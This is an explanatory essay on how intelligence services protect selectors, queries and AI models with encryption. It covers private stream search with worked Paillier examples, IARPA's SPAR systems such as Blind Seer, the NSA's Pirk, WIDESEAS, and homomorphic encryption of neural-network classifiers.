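# Encrypting AI Models and Analytic Tools in Intelligence Work

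## What intelligence services want to hide, and what encryption can do

Intelligence services depend on analytic tools such as lists of phone numbers and keywords to search for, software that follows a chain of calls from one phone to the next, and trained models that transcribe speech or pick a face out of a crowd. Many of these tools become less useful once the people being watched know about them, so governments classify them. But a tool has to run where the data is, which may be on a phone company's servers, in a rented data centre or on an ally's network. Encrypting a model or a search scrambles it mathematically so that people who run or break into those machines cannot read it, ideally even while it is running.

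Intelligence services also face encryption used by the people they watch. The National Academies' *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022), a study for the US Director of National Intelligence, describes encryption as both necessary to protect intelligence work and an obstacle to collection. Its committee expected the American advantage in cryptography to "diminish if not disappear" as China and other adversaries made advances and European academics kept investing. A service that encrypts a tool therefore cannot count on its opponents being worse at codebreaking.

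### The things worth hiding

Signals intelligence, which draws on phone calls, email, radar and other electronic signals, shows where intelligence services use analytic tools. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) divides the work into five steps. The US National Security Agency (NSA) extracts a readable stream from a source such as a cable or radio link, filters it for items of interest, stores those in a database, analyses them, and sends the findings to policymakers and other agencies. The filter often follows a rule called a discriminant, such as "all telephone calls from France to Yemen". The rule has to be simple because the filter applies it in real time.

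Rules like this rely on selectors, which are search terms, such as phone numbers, addresses or keywords, that pick out the communications a service wants. But under Section 702, the US law on targeting foreigners abroad, a selector must be a specific facility like a phone number or email address and cannot be a name, word or phrase, as Brand (2016) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. Selectors probably lose their value more easily than anything else a service owns. A target who learns that a number is on the list can buy a new phone, or keep the old one and use it to plant false leads. Services can lose whole channels in the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011), observers believe that public news of American success in monitoring a channel would lead its users to abandon it. A selector can also reveal where it came from. The National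 Research Council imagines an email address taken from a terrorist's smartphone at the time of arrest. Associates who found that address in a filter could guess that investigators had got into the phone.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes weights as the product of significant research and computing effort. A thief gets the benefit of that work without doing it. With an intelligence model, the greater harm may be that an opponent can learn to evade it. If the model spots missile launchers in satellite photographs, an opponent with the weights can privately test paint schemes and netting against it thousands of times, until one hides the launcher.

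Training data shows what a service has collected and, by omission, what it has missed. An adversary who can alter the data can give the model a blind spot. The NSA describes the job of its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which handles these problems, as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The centre's name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

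Intelligence services also want to hide their analysts' queries. A counterterrorism inquiry generally starts from a "seed", one identifier that seems relevant to a threat. The analyst searches the database for everyone who has been in touch with the seed, and then for everyone who has been in touch with those contacts. Some queries run automatically every day. An opponent who read a log of these queries could learn who is under suspicion, how far the inquiry has got, and who has escaped notice so far. According to the National Research Council, the queries are usually so highly classified that outsiders have to take the agency's word that its audits of them are sound. The results are sensitive too, because they record what the service believes, and an opponent who reads them can tell which deceptions are working.

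The pipeline that joins these pieces is worth hiding too. It includes the places where the service taps communications, the formats its software can read, and the programs, which US agencies call analytics, that issue queries and process the answers with no analyst in between. Someone who knew only that a filter saves direct calls between two countries could evade it by routing calls through a third. Congress has also addressed weak points of this kind in AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence act of December 2025, requires the NSA's director to write guidance against theft of AI by hostile states. The director must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help such a state make its own progress or compromise American systems.

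### Who the adversaries are

The National Research Council names three broad threats to databases of intercepted communications: outsiders such as hackers and foreign intelligence agencies, lone insiders, and misuse by the intelligence agencies themselves. Guarding against agency misuse protects the public more than the tool. These two aims can conflict, because making searches unreadable to anyone outside the agency also prevents outsiders from checking them.

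More people can get access to a tool once it leaves an agency's own building. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, lists the parties that might look into a running program on somebody else's computer: other applications, the operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides one machine among several customers), system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone who can physically touch the hardware. These parties don't have to be hostile to pose a risk, because a foreign service could use a bribe or a break-in at a cloud company to see whatever the company's administrators can see. Allies are a milder case, since they are entitled to some answers but perhaps not to the tool that produced them. Someone who can only send questions to a model can still try model extraction, which means reconstructing the model, or a close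 copy, from its answers.

### Keys, and the three states of data

Encryption uses a key, in effect a large secret number, to turn readable data into ciphertext. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It is fast, but both sides need the key beforehand. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Because public-key methods are slow, most systems use them only to agree on a symmetric key, which then encrypts the data.

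A cryptographic doctrine from 1883 holds that security should depend on keeping the key secret, never the method. The National Research Council explains that the method is hard to hide and hard to replace because every sender and receiver has a copy, while only two or a few parties hold a given key, and only for a limited time. Intelligence tools fit this doctrine badly because a widely used model, like the method, has copies in many places and can't be replaced quickly, yet the service needs it to stay secret.

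Encryption can reduce the amount of data an intelligence service has to keep secret. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, while a common type of symmetric key is 32 bytes long. Once the service has encrypted the model, it can store the encrypted file almost anywhere and concentrate on guarding the key.

This works until somebody needs to run the model. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes three states of data: at rest (in storage), in transit (moving across a network) and in use (being processed). Encryption is now common for the first two. But Bartock and colleagues point out that in a traditional cloud, the machine decrypts data to process it.

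A neural network multiplies its weights by numbers from the input, billions of times over. Suppose one weight is 3 and the input is 2. Ordinary encryption might turn the 3 into 9,417. Doubling that gives 18,834, which decrypts to nonsense instead of 6, because cipher designers deliberately remove any regularity that would survive multiplication. The machine therefore has to hold the unencrypted weights in memory, and anyone who can read that memory can copy them. If the model runs constantly, the weights may stay there for weeks.

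Searching encrypted data presents the same difficulty, but there is a partial solution. Some encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same phone number always gives the same ciphertext, so a database can match numbers without decrypting them. The National Research Council notes, however, that this reveals which values are equal. For example, the database's host could not read a phone number but could see that the same one appeared forty times on Tuesday.

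### Three ways to protect a running model

Encryption in use means protecting data or a model while a computer is working on it. The three main approaches differ mostly in whom the owner has to trust.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted values and gives an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards* (Martindale, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report on nuclear inspections, gives the simplest example: 2 and 3 are encrypted, the ciphertexts are added, and the sum decrypts to 5. In a toy version, the key holder hides the 2 by adding 17 and the 3 by adding 40. A stranger adds 19 and 43 to get 62, and the key holder subtracts 57 (17 + 40) to get 5. Real schemes can also multiply, and the two operations are enough to carry out or approximate much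 of a neural network. However, each step adds a little random noise, which eventually makes the answer wrong unless a computationally heavy clean-up step removes it. Encryption also makes the data larger, and in one scheme a megabyte can become 16 gigabytes. In 2015 the National Research Council judged the general method at least a million times too slow to be practical. The Oak Ridge report, five years later, describes CryptoNets, a system that read handwritten digits under encryption. One run took 250 seconds but could process many images at once, so the system handled about 59,000 an hour.

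Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. One technique is to split each number into shares that add up to it, so 12 might become 5, −20 and 27, and give one share to each of three servers. No single share reveals the 12, but the servers can calculate with their shares and reconstruct only the final answer. The function is normally public, so a service that wants to hide a model has to enter the weights as one of the private inputs. The National Research Council mentions a research design that suits intelligence work fairly well, in which one party issues queries, a second authorises them and a third holds the data and runs the search. The obvious weakness is collusion, since servers that pool their shares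 can recover the input. As Martindale and colleagues explain, a party may also break the protocol's rules to distort the result or learn more than it should, and protocols that withstand this can be even slower.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operator. The chip decrypts the model only inside that part. Before it does, it produces an attestation, a signed record of the hardware and software it is running. The model's owner checks the attestation and releases the key only if it is satisfactory. Bartock and colleagues describe a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample health data in this way. Attestation lets the owner check the code, which the Confidential Computing Consortium sees as a clear advantage over homomorphic encryption, because homomorphic encryption by itself cannot show that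 the host ran the right calculation. But the owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the signature, and the protection fails if someone finds a way into the chip.

### Permission, clearance and the duty to share

Most secrecy inside an intelligence agency comes from access control rather than from any of these methods. Access control means rules about who may see or do what, and the software and staff to enforce them. The National Research Council pictures a database behind a boundary with a single gate, where software called the guard checks every query against policy and logs it. The data can also carry labels. Accumulo, a database that the NSA developed and later released as open-source software, labels each item with who may read it.

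Access control and encryption both stop people from reading data, but access control works only while the machine enforcing it is uncompromised. Malware that takes over the operating system can bypass it. Encryption can protect data even on a machine that an enemy fully controls, but anyone with the key can read everything it decrypts. A guard that inspects queries can apply a rule like "trace contacts for at most two hops", which an ordinary key cannot do. Even an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet or to less protected networks, needs something like a guard, because malware can arrive on a USB stick. Neither method does much to stop an authorised analyst from misusing what is on the screen. The council's answer to such misuse is auditing and the threat of punishment.

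The software builds on a much older system of paper rules. The US government grades information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by the damage its disclosure would do, and agencies put the most sensitive material into compartments with their own access lists. According to the Congressional Research Service, a reader needs both a clearance and a "need to know", a work-related reason for seeing that particular document.

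The attacks of September 11, 2001 turned opinion against this arrangement. Investigators found many clues to the plot scattered through the files of different agencies. A later commission, on weapons of mass destruction, made the more general objection that the holder of a piece of information on a network cannot be sure who will need it. In 2004 Congress passed a reform act that created a Director of National Intelligence with authority to make agencies share information. A directive issued at the very end of the George W. Bush administration went further, giving agencies a "responsibility to provide" it.

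The results were mixed. In December 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit, although his father had warned American embassy officers about him and the government held other reports that nobody had connected. The opposite failure followed months later, when a soldier in Iraq reportedly copied many thousands of State Department cables, which ended up with WikiLeaks. The cables had been available on a military network with 400,000 to 500,000 users. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, spoke of looking for the "sweet spot" between sharing and security. It's hard to see how anyone could find it with a rule about documents alone.

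Tools make the bargain harder. An agency that shares a report gives away one finding, while an agency that shares a selector list or a model also gives away the means to dodge the next search. This is the main attraction of encryption in use for intelligence work. It might let a partner, a phone company or a field unit get the benefit of a tool without ever holding a readable copy. How far that works varies a great deal, and four questions bring out the differences:

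1. What does the service hide? A system may protect the selectors but expose the results, or protect the weights in storage and nowhere else.
2. From whom? Protection against a thief with a stolen disk may do nothing against the administrator of the machine.
3. Who holds the key? That person or device can undo the protection, under orders or by mistake.
4. What still leaks? Even in a scheme where all the processing happens under encryption, the National Research Council allows that the host can see the size of the data and the result, and perhaps something of the shape of the question.

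## Hidden search terms on outside servers: the NSA's private search

An intelligence agency can't leave its classified filtering rules unprotected on an outside machine, such as a router that carries the traffic it wants to search. According to Ostrovsky and Skeith's *Private Searching on Streaming Data* (2007; shorter version presented in 2005), agencies instead copied the whole stream to a secure site, applied the rules there and threw nearly everything away. This keeps the rules secret, but the agency has to pay to move and store data it doesn't want, and it may lose some of the stream if the connection fails.

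Ostrovsky and Skeith proposed a private search method in which the computer running the search learns neither the search terms nor what matched. The agency puts an encrypted filter on the outside computer and later collects an encrypted set of results. An enemy who captures the computer can't tell which words the filter looks for, even by taking it apart and feeding it test documents.

The idea grew out of private information retrieval, methods for fetching something from a database without letting the host learn what was fetched. The crudest method is to download the entire database. Cryptographers had found methods that send much less data, but the person searching had to know the size of the database in advance and usually got back one item per query. These methods were a poor fit for an agency that wants every match from a stream, which has no fixed size.

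### How the filter works

The agency starts with a public dictionary, such as an ordinary English one. It encrypts a 1 for each secret keyword and a 0 for every other word, then sends the whole list to the outside server. The encryption is randomized, so two encrypted zeros look no more alike than an encrypted zero and an encrypted one.

The server can read the documents but cannot decrypt the entries in the list. When a document arrives, the server looks up the entry for each different word in it and combines those entries into an encrypted count of the secret keywords the document contains. It then multiplies the document by this encrypted count. A document with two keywords becomes an encryption of twice the document, and a document with none becomes an encryption of zero. The server adds the result to an encrypted store called a buffer, where adding zero leaves the underlying contents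 unchanged. The server follows the same steps whether or not a document matches, so an observer learns nothing from watching it work.

All this requires homomorphic encryption that can add. Ostrovsky and Skeith used the Paillier cryptosystem, in which the key holder picks two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To encrypt a number m, the sender picks a random number r and calculates

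c = (1 + n)ᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after dividing by n². The second factor, rⁿ, acts as a mask. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the messages inside them, and raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies its message:

E(a) · E(b) = E(a + b) and E(a)ᵏ = E(k · a)

To decrypt, the key holder first divides c by n. The remainder is the same as that of rⁿ, and someone who knows p and q can work back from it to r. Taking the mask off c leaves (1 + n)ᵐ. This equals 1 + mn, because every later term of the expansion is a multiple of n² and drops out. So

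m = ((c / rⁿ mod n²) − 1) / n

Anyone who could split n into its primes could do the same, so a real n is hundreds of digits long.

A small example shows the whole process. Let p = 5 and q = 7, so n = 35 and n² = 1,225. The dictionary has four words, and the agency is secretly searching for two of them, "centrifuge" and "valve".

| Word | Hidden value | Random r | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
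| harvest | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| centrifuge | 1 | 3 | 1,027 |
| wedding | 0 | 4 | 324 |
| valve | 1 | 8 | 477 |

For "harvest", 2³⁵ leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 1,225. For "centrifuge", 3³⁵ leaves 607. Encrypting a 1 also requires multiplying by 36, and 36 × 607 = 21,852, which leaves 1,027. The server receives only the words and the last column.

Suppose a document contains "harvest", "centrifuge" and "valve", and its full text, written as a number, is 7. The server multiplies the three entries: 18 × 1,027 × 477 = 8,817,822, which leaves 272, an encryption of 2, the number of keywords in the document. The server then raises 272 to the power 7, which leaves 538, an encryption of 2 × 7 = 14. It puts the pair (272, 538) into a slot in the buffer.

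A second document, represented by the number 10, contains "harvest" and "wedding". The product is 18 × 324 = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 932, and 932¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 99. Both remainders are encryptions of 0. If the server multiplies them into the same slot, the slot changes to (1,154, 587). Both numbers in the slot are now different, but they still encrypt 2 and 14.

The agency collects the slot and decrypts its two values, 1,154 and 587. Dividing 1,154 by 35 leaves 34. Because the agency knows the primes, it can work out the exponent 11. It raises 34 to that power and divides by 35, which leaves an r of 34. The mask, 34³⁵, leaves 1,224 when divided by 1,225. Removing it gives 71, because 71 × 1,224 = 86,904, which leaves 1,154 when divided by 1,225. Then (71 − 1) / 35 = 2. The same steps on 587 give an r of 13, a mask of 832 and an unmasked value of 491, and (491 − 1) / 35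 = 14. The document is 14 / 2 = 7.

Ostrovsky and Skeith proved that the filter is as secure as the encryption. In their test, an opponent names two sets of keywords, receives a filter for one of them and has to say which set it was made for. An opponent who could do noticeably better than guessing could also distinguish Paillier encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

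On one processor, the private search was far too slow for a busy router. With an n of 1,024 bits, each entry takes 256 bytes, so a dictionary of 100,000 words makes a manageable filter of about 26 megabytes. But the server has to raise a number to a huge power for each 128 bytes of text, which took a 2 GHz Pentium of the time just under 0.03 seconds. At that rate, the processor gets through a little over four kilobytes a second.

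The filter is also limited to finding documents that contain at least one of the keywords. It can't require both "centrifuge" and "valve" unless the dictionary lists pairs of words, and 100,000 words make billions of pairs. Ostrovsky and Skeith found a way to require one word from each of two lists by using a different cryptosystem.

### When matches collide

Two matching documents may land in the same slot. Suppose a third document contains one keyword and is represented by the number 5. Adding it to the slot that holds 2 and 14 makes 3 and 19. Working with remainders after division by 35, the agency divides 19 by 3 and gets 18 (because 3 × 18 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 19), but no such document exists. The filter therefore attaches a pattern of check digits to each document. Adding two patterns almost always produces an invalid one, so the agency can recognise a collision and discard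 it.

To avoid losing both documents, the server writes each one into several random slots. If the agency expects up to d matches and wants g copies of each, it provides a buffer with 2 × g × d slots. Each copy then has a more than 60% chance of being alone in its slot. The chance that every copy of a document collides is below 1/2ᵍ, and the chance of losing any of the d documents is below d/2ᵍ. For 100 documents and 13 copies of each, that limit is 100/8,192, or about 1.2%. But the buffer has to be about 50 times the size of the documents, because each document needs 26 slots and Paillier encryption doubles the size of everything.

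Bethencourt, Song and Waters (2006), in *New Techniques for Private Stream Searching*, noticed that a collision adds documents together without destroying information, so school algebra can separate them. In their scheme, the server copies each document into about half the slots, in a pattern the agency can reproduce. The agency uses a separate encrypted record to learn which documents probably matched and how many keywords each contained.

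In their example the server has processed seven documents, and the record points to numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7. The counts for these turn out to be 1, 2, 1 and 0, so document 7 was a false alarm. The four slots, once decrypted, give four equations:

- f₁ + f₅ = 32
- f₁ + 2f₃ + f₇ = 32
- f₁ + f₇ = 10
- 2f₃ + f₅ = 44

Document 7 contributes nothing, so f₁ is 10, f₅ is 22 and f₃ is 11. In a more realistic test, the scheme recovered all the matching documents more than 99% of the time with a buffer only 1.2 times their size, while the original scheme needed up to 24 times (both before Paillier's doubling). But the agency has to check the number of every document in the stream to see whether it matched, so decoding takes longer as the stream grows. Ostrovsky and Skeith objected that this gives up one of the aims of a streaming filter.

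The public dictionary is a more serious problem for intelligence work. No ordinary dictionary contains selectors such as phone numbers, and adding them would reveal what the agency is searching for. Bethencourt and colleagues replaced the dictionary with a hash function, a public formula that turns any string of characters into a position in a table. The agency puts an encrypted 1 at the position of each selector and encrypted zeros everywhere else. The server applies the formula to each word it processes, so it needs no dictionary. But different words can share a position, so the agency also receives some documents that match by accident.

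This version suits computer defence well. A security agency may know that an internet address belongs to a hacking group and want companies to look for it in their traffic. But if one company leaks the address, the group switches to a new one. With an encrypted packet filter, a company checks its traffic without learning the address, and the agency decrypts the results and decides whether to warn the company. A warning may reveal one address, but the rest stay secret. Researchers had a working prototype by 2013.

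The size of such a filter depends on how many false matches the agency will accept. Hiding 1,000 addresses while keeping accidental matches to about one packet in a thousand requires a table with a million positions. At 256 bytes each, the table takes up 256 megabytes. Hiding 10,000 addresses at the same rate of accidental matches would need a table ten times as large.

### Searching a partner's database: SPAR and Blind Seer

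Unlike a stream, a stored database can have an index, which makes ordinary searches fast by letting them skip nearly all the records. In a private search, however, skipping a record reveals to the host that it didn't match. With only two parties, the host therefore has to process every record for every query, unless the two do a lot of work in advance.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, looked for a way round this in its Security and Privacy Assurance Research programme (SPAR), which ran from October 2011 to June 2014. Kolesnikov (2014), who helped design one of the programme's systems, suggested in a talk that it grew out of questions about privacy within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The systems were meant to be no more than five times slower than an unprotected one. In MIT Lincoln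 Laboratory's evaluation, *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) Pilot Final Report*, Fuller, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) attribute much of the systems' speed to the use of a third party. The data owner gives an encrypted copy of the database to an independent server that has no key to the records, and the agency searches that copy.

Columbia University and Bell Labs built a SPAR system called Blind Seer. *Blind Seer*, a May 2014 paper by Pappas, Krell and colleagues, gives the example of a law enforcement agency that needs to search airline passenger lists. The names it is looking for are classified, and so is the fact that a name appears on a list. Airlines usually solve this by handing over all their lists. With Blind Seer, the agency would get only the records it asked for, and the airlines would not find out which they were.

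Blind Seer's index is a tree whose leaves are the individual records. Each branching point has a Bloom filter, a compact summary of all the words in the records below it. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Adding a word sets 20 of them to 1, in positions that depend on the word. A search for a word checks whether its 20 bits are all 1. This test always finds a word that is there, and at Blind Seer's settings it wrongly reports a match for an absent word about once in a million tests.

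The data owner encrypts these filters. At each branching point, the agency and the server use a garbled circuit, a kind of secure multiparty computation in which one side scrambles a logic circuit and the other runs it without seeing what the values mean. The circuit checks whether the filter contains what the agency is looking for. The server learns the yes-or-no answer but not the search terms. If the answer is no, the search skips that branch.

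Pappas and colleagues tested Blind Seer, a private search system, on 100 million records totalling 10 terabytes. Many queries ran 1.2 to 3 times slower than in MySQL, a widely used database without private search, though some took considerably longer.

The speed of the search depends on how the records are arranged, as Fuller and colleagues illustrate with a search for John Smith. If the database has one John Smith, no other Johns and no other Smiths, the search goes straight to the right leaf. But if every odd-numbered record is a John with another surname and every even-numbered record is a Smith with another first name, each branching point has both a John and a Smith below it. The search then goes through the entire tree and finds no match.

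In July 2015 IARPA tried Blind Seer and two other SPAR systems on real government data in a classified cloud. ESPADA, from IBM Research and the University of California at Irvine, looks up one search term and then checks the matching records for the others. Stealth, from Stealth Software Technologies, keeps a separate index for each field. Lincoln Laboratory loaded 10 million records into each system and timed 202 queries that government staff had written.

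| System | Median, simple queries (seconds) | Median, complex queries (seconds) | Slowest complex query (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Seer | 145 | 343 | 53,600 |
| ESPADA | 1.08 | 4.28 | 3,220 |
| Stealth | 18.2 | 18.7 | 175 |
| MySQL, unprotected | 0.03 | 0.15 | 51.2 |

On simple queries, Blind Seer's median query time was thousands of times MySQL's, and its slowest query took nearly 15 hours. The pilot was not an entirely fair test. The queries crossed a network that carried other traffic, and a data-conversion mistake had left about 8.3 million of the 10 million records as duplicates. Fuller and colleagues point out that Blind Seer is sensitive to both the network and the variety in the data. Its developers later reported at least a fivefold improvement, which Lincoln Laboratory had not checked. Still, the pilot probably gives a better idea of daily use than the laboratory figures,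 because real databases are messy and analysts don't choose their queries to suit the index.

The operators found the systems' speed acceptable overall, and cared more about knowing how long a query would take than about the average time. The evaluators thought people would accept slower searches in return for data they could not otherwise get. If the same software were added to an existing arrangement, users would notice only the slower work, because they would never see the gain in privacy. In 2015 the evaluators judged the software fit for a very limited deployment, with one user at a time and a single table of data.

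### Pirk and WIDESEAS

The NSA developed the first algorithms and code for Pirk, a private search program, and made them public, according to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The project's home page, *Apache Pirk (incubating)*, describes a Querier, which encrypts the question, and a Responder, which runs the encrypted question over its own data and sends back an encrypted answer. Pirk's main algorithm, Wideskies, uses Paillier encryption, and the software can spread the work over many machines. The foundation has since retired the project.

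The NSA could give away Pirk, its tool for secret searches, because only the key has to stay secret. A company that agrees to run somebody else's encrypted query has good reason to want to read the software first, and publishing the code makes that possible. Pirk's release does not show how much the NSA used it in its own operations.

Speed remained the main obstacle. In *WIDESEAS*, Dams, Lataille and colleagues (2019) replaced the Paillier scheme in EncryptedQuery, another open-source private search program, with a newer one called BFV. Paillier can only add encrypted values, while BFV can also multiply them. The agency can therefore send a shorter query, which the server expands into the full one by multiplying parts of it together. BFV's security depends on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that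 these problems are hard, and this uncertainty matters more since the NSA's encryption warning of December 2026.

Dams and colleagues tested WIDESEAS on one thread of a MacBook Pro, searching a tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) of data for a single selector. The laptop took 0.41 seconds to create the 64-mebibyte (about 67-megabyte) query. The search took 0.51 days, at 23.67 mebibytes a second, and returned a 4-mebibyte answer. The Paillier version was at least a hundred times slower, so the same search would have taken more than seven weeks.

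Searching for one phone number takes twelve hours on one laptop thread, but a data centre has far more threads. If the work divided evenly over 100 threads of the same speed, it would take between seven and eight minutes. That would be quick enough for many investigations, though not for an analyst who wants to follow a chain of contacts from one number to the next. WIDESEAS also has no index, so the server has to go through all the data for every search. Multiplication under encryption can also help to hide a whole trained model, as the company Enveil has tried to do.

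### What the host can still see

The host of a private search can see that someone is searching and normally who sent the query. It also knows how large the query is, when it runs and which data it covers. With Ostrovsky and Skeith's filter, the host also has the dictionary of possible search terms. If that dictionary contains only centrifuge parts, the host can infer the subject even if encryption hides which entries are being searched for. In Pirk, both sides share a description of the data and the types of query, so the host may know that the agency is searching by phone number without knowing the number.

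The size of the buffer suggests how many matches the agency expects, and the timing of the agency's collections can reveal its search terms. If the agency empties the buffer whenever it is nearly full, an opponent could send a burst of messages containing a suspected keyword and see whether the agency collects early. Ostrovsky and Skeith warn against timing collections this way, and a fixed timetable avoids the problem.

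Blind Seer leaks more than this because of its index. The server sees which branches the search follows, and after enough queries it can begin to infer statistics about the data. A reset limits how much the server learns over time but can't remove the leak. The three parties also have to stay independent. If the server secretly cooperates with the data owner, the two can learn a lot about the agency's queries, and if it cooperates with the agency, they can learn a lot about the owner's data. For an agency that wants to search a foreign company's records, finding a third party that both sides trust to run the server may be harder than the cryptography.

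Ostrovsky and Skeith's filter keeps its keywords secret on a captured router, but it can't ensure that the captor runs it honestly. The captor could discard documents before the filter processes them, or send back a buffer full of zeros. The agency might then conclude that nothing had matched.

A phone company that runs an encrypted filter can't tell whether the filter is searching for a terrorist or a journalist, and Germany's dispute over selectors supplied by the NSA shows how much that can matter between allies. SPAR offered a partial remedy, in which the data owner sets rules and the system checks each query against them without showing the owner the query. In tests linked to the 2015 pilot, one rule limited searches to a period of less than 94 days, but a date rule doesn't restrict whose name can be searched. Blind Seer blocked every query that broke the rules, but it also blocked many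 that followed them, probably because of software faults.

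## Encrypted models run on other people's data: IARPA, DARPA and Army projects

The encrypted filter in a private search is a very simple model. It gives each secret keyword a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0, and the host adds up the weights of the words in a document but cannot read the weights. A trained model also multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, but its weights can be any numbers and there may be billions of them. Homomorphic encryption can hide those weights too, but the computation required rises steeply with the size and depth of the model.

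The owner trains the model at a secure site on sensitive data, such as recordings of an enemy's radars, and encrypts the model with a key that never leaves the site. A less trusted computer, perhaps at an ally's listening post, then runs the encrypted model on local data, which can stay unencrypted. The computer sends the encrypted answers back for the owner to decrypt. Someone who captures the computer gets the local data but can't read the model or its answers.

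Most research on encrypted AI deals with the reverse arrangement, in which a customer sends an encrypted question to a company, which runs its own unencrypted model on it without being able to read the question. The two arrangements use much the same mathematics, but a model that runs fast on encrypted input may not run as fast when the model itself is encrypted.

### A classifier with encrypted weights

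Suppose an army has a classifier that tells missile launchers from ordinary trucks by three measurements of a vehicle. It multiplies the measurements by the weights 2, −1 and 3, adds the results to an offset of −4, and reports a launcher if the score is above zero. For a vehicle with measurements of 1, 2 and 2, the score is

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 2) + (3 × 2) − 4 = 2

Paillier encryption, which the first private search filters used, is enough to hide this classifier. With the small key from the earlier example (n = 35 and n² = 1,225), numbers wrap around at 35, so −1 becomes 34 and −4 becomes 31. The owner encrypts four numbers:

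| Part of the classifier | Hidden value | Random r | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2 | 2 | 53 |
| Second weight | −1 | 3 | 187 |
| Third weight | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Offset | −4 | 8 | 302 |

The host receives only the last column. As in the search filter, raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the number hidden inside it, and multiplying encrypted numbers together adds the hidden numbers. The host therefore raises each encrypted weight to the power of the matching measurement and multiplies everything together. The product, 53¹ × 187² × 44² × 302, leaves a remainder of 904 when divided by 1,225. The owner decrypts 904 in the same way as before and finds that the random number r is 29 and the mask is 99. Removing the mask leaves 71, and (71 − 1) / 35 = 2, which means the vehicle is probably a launcher.

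The score has to stay encrypted because a host that could read scores would need only four inputs to extract this classifier. Measurements of (0, 0, 0) give the offset, −4. Measurements of (1, 0, 0) give −2, so the first weight is 2, and two more inputs give the other two weights. Soldiers beside the computer can't read the score either, so they have to wait for the owner to decrypt it and reply, and an enemy who has captured the computer may learn something from the replies. Keeping a copy of the key in the field would avoid the wait, but anyone who captured it could decrypt the model.

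The data owner also takes a risk, because an encrypted model can be designed to extract its data. For example, a classifier with weights of 1, 0 and 0 and no offset returns the first measurement unchanged. The data owner can't tell these encrypted weights from any others, so it may be handing over its data one number at a time. It can limit how many results it sends back, but it can't read them.

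### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network calculates many scores like this one, applies a non-linear function to each, and feeds the outputs into another layer of weights. Paillier fails at the second layer because the host has only ciphertexts of the scores and weights, and multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their values, not the product. If the layer has to multiply the score of 2 by a weight of 5, the host gets an encryption of 7 instead of 10.

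Newer schemes can multiply encrypted values. WIDESEAS uses BFV, which works on whole numbers. CKKS, which is common in encrypted neural networks, works on approximate decimals. Both schemes add a little random noise to hide each value, and multiplication increases the noise.

The effect is easy to see in a toy scheme that is far too weak for real use. The secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the owner adds a random multiple of 10, which is the noise, and a random multiple of 1,001:

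- 2 + 30 + (5 × 1,001) = 5,037
- 3 + 20 + (4 × 1,001) = 4,027

To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001 and takes the last digit of the remainder. For 5,037 the remainder is 32, so the digit is 2. Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 20,283,999, which leaves a remainder of 736. Its last digit is 6, the right answer for 2 × 3, but the remainder has grown from 32 to 736 and can't go above 1,000. If the host then multiplies the result by an encryption of 1 that has a remainder of 11, the answer should still be 6. But 736 × 11 is 8,096, which is more than the key, so the owner gets a remainder of 88 and reads 8.

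A larger key leaves room for more multiplications but makes every ciphertext bigger and slower to work with. Deep networks therefore usually rely on bootstrapping, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. Decryption is itself a calculation, so the host can carry it out under encryption. The owner gives the host an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the host uses it to run the decryption steps on the noisy ciphertext. Because the key is encrypted, the result is a new ciphertext of the same value, and the host never sees the value. Decryption removes the old noise, so the new ciphertext has only the noise that the decryption steps added. If that leaves room for at least one more multiplication, the host can repeat the process and keep calculating indefinitely.

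In CKKS, each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance, and bootstrapping restores it. Bootstrapping adds a small error, and Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, describe it as slow.

The non-linear functions cause a different problem. A common one turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, but a host that can't read a number can't tell whether it is negative. The host can only add and multiply, so designers replace the function with a polynomial. For inputs between −4 and 4, the best polynomial that goes no higher than x² is

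x²/8 + x/2 + 1/4

It turns 2 into 1.75, when the right answer is 2, and −2 into −0.25, when the right answer is 0. Within the range, its error is at most 0.25. Outside the range, it can be badly wrong. For example, it turns 12 into 24.25. Higher powers of x give a closer fit but need more multiplications, and so more bootstrapping.

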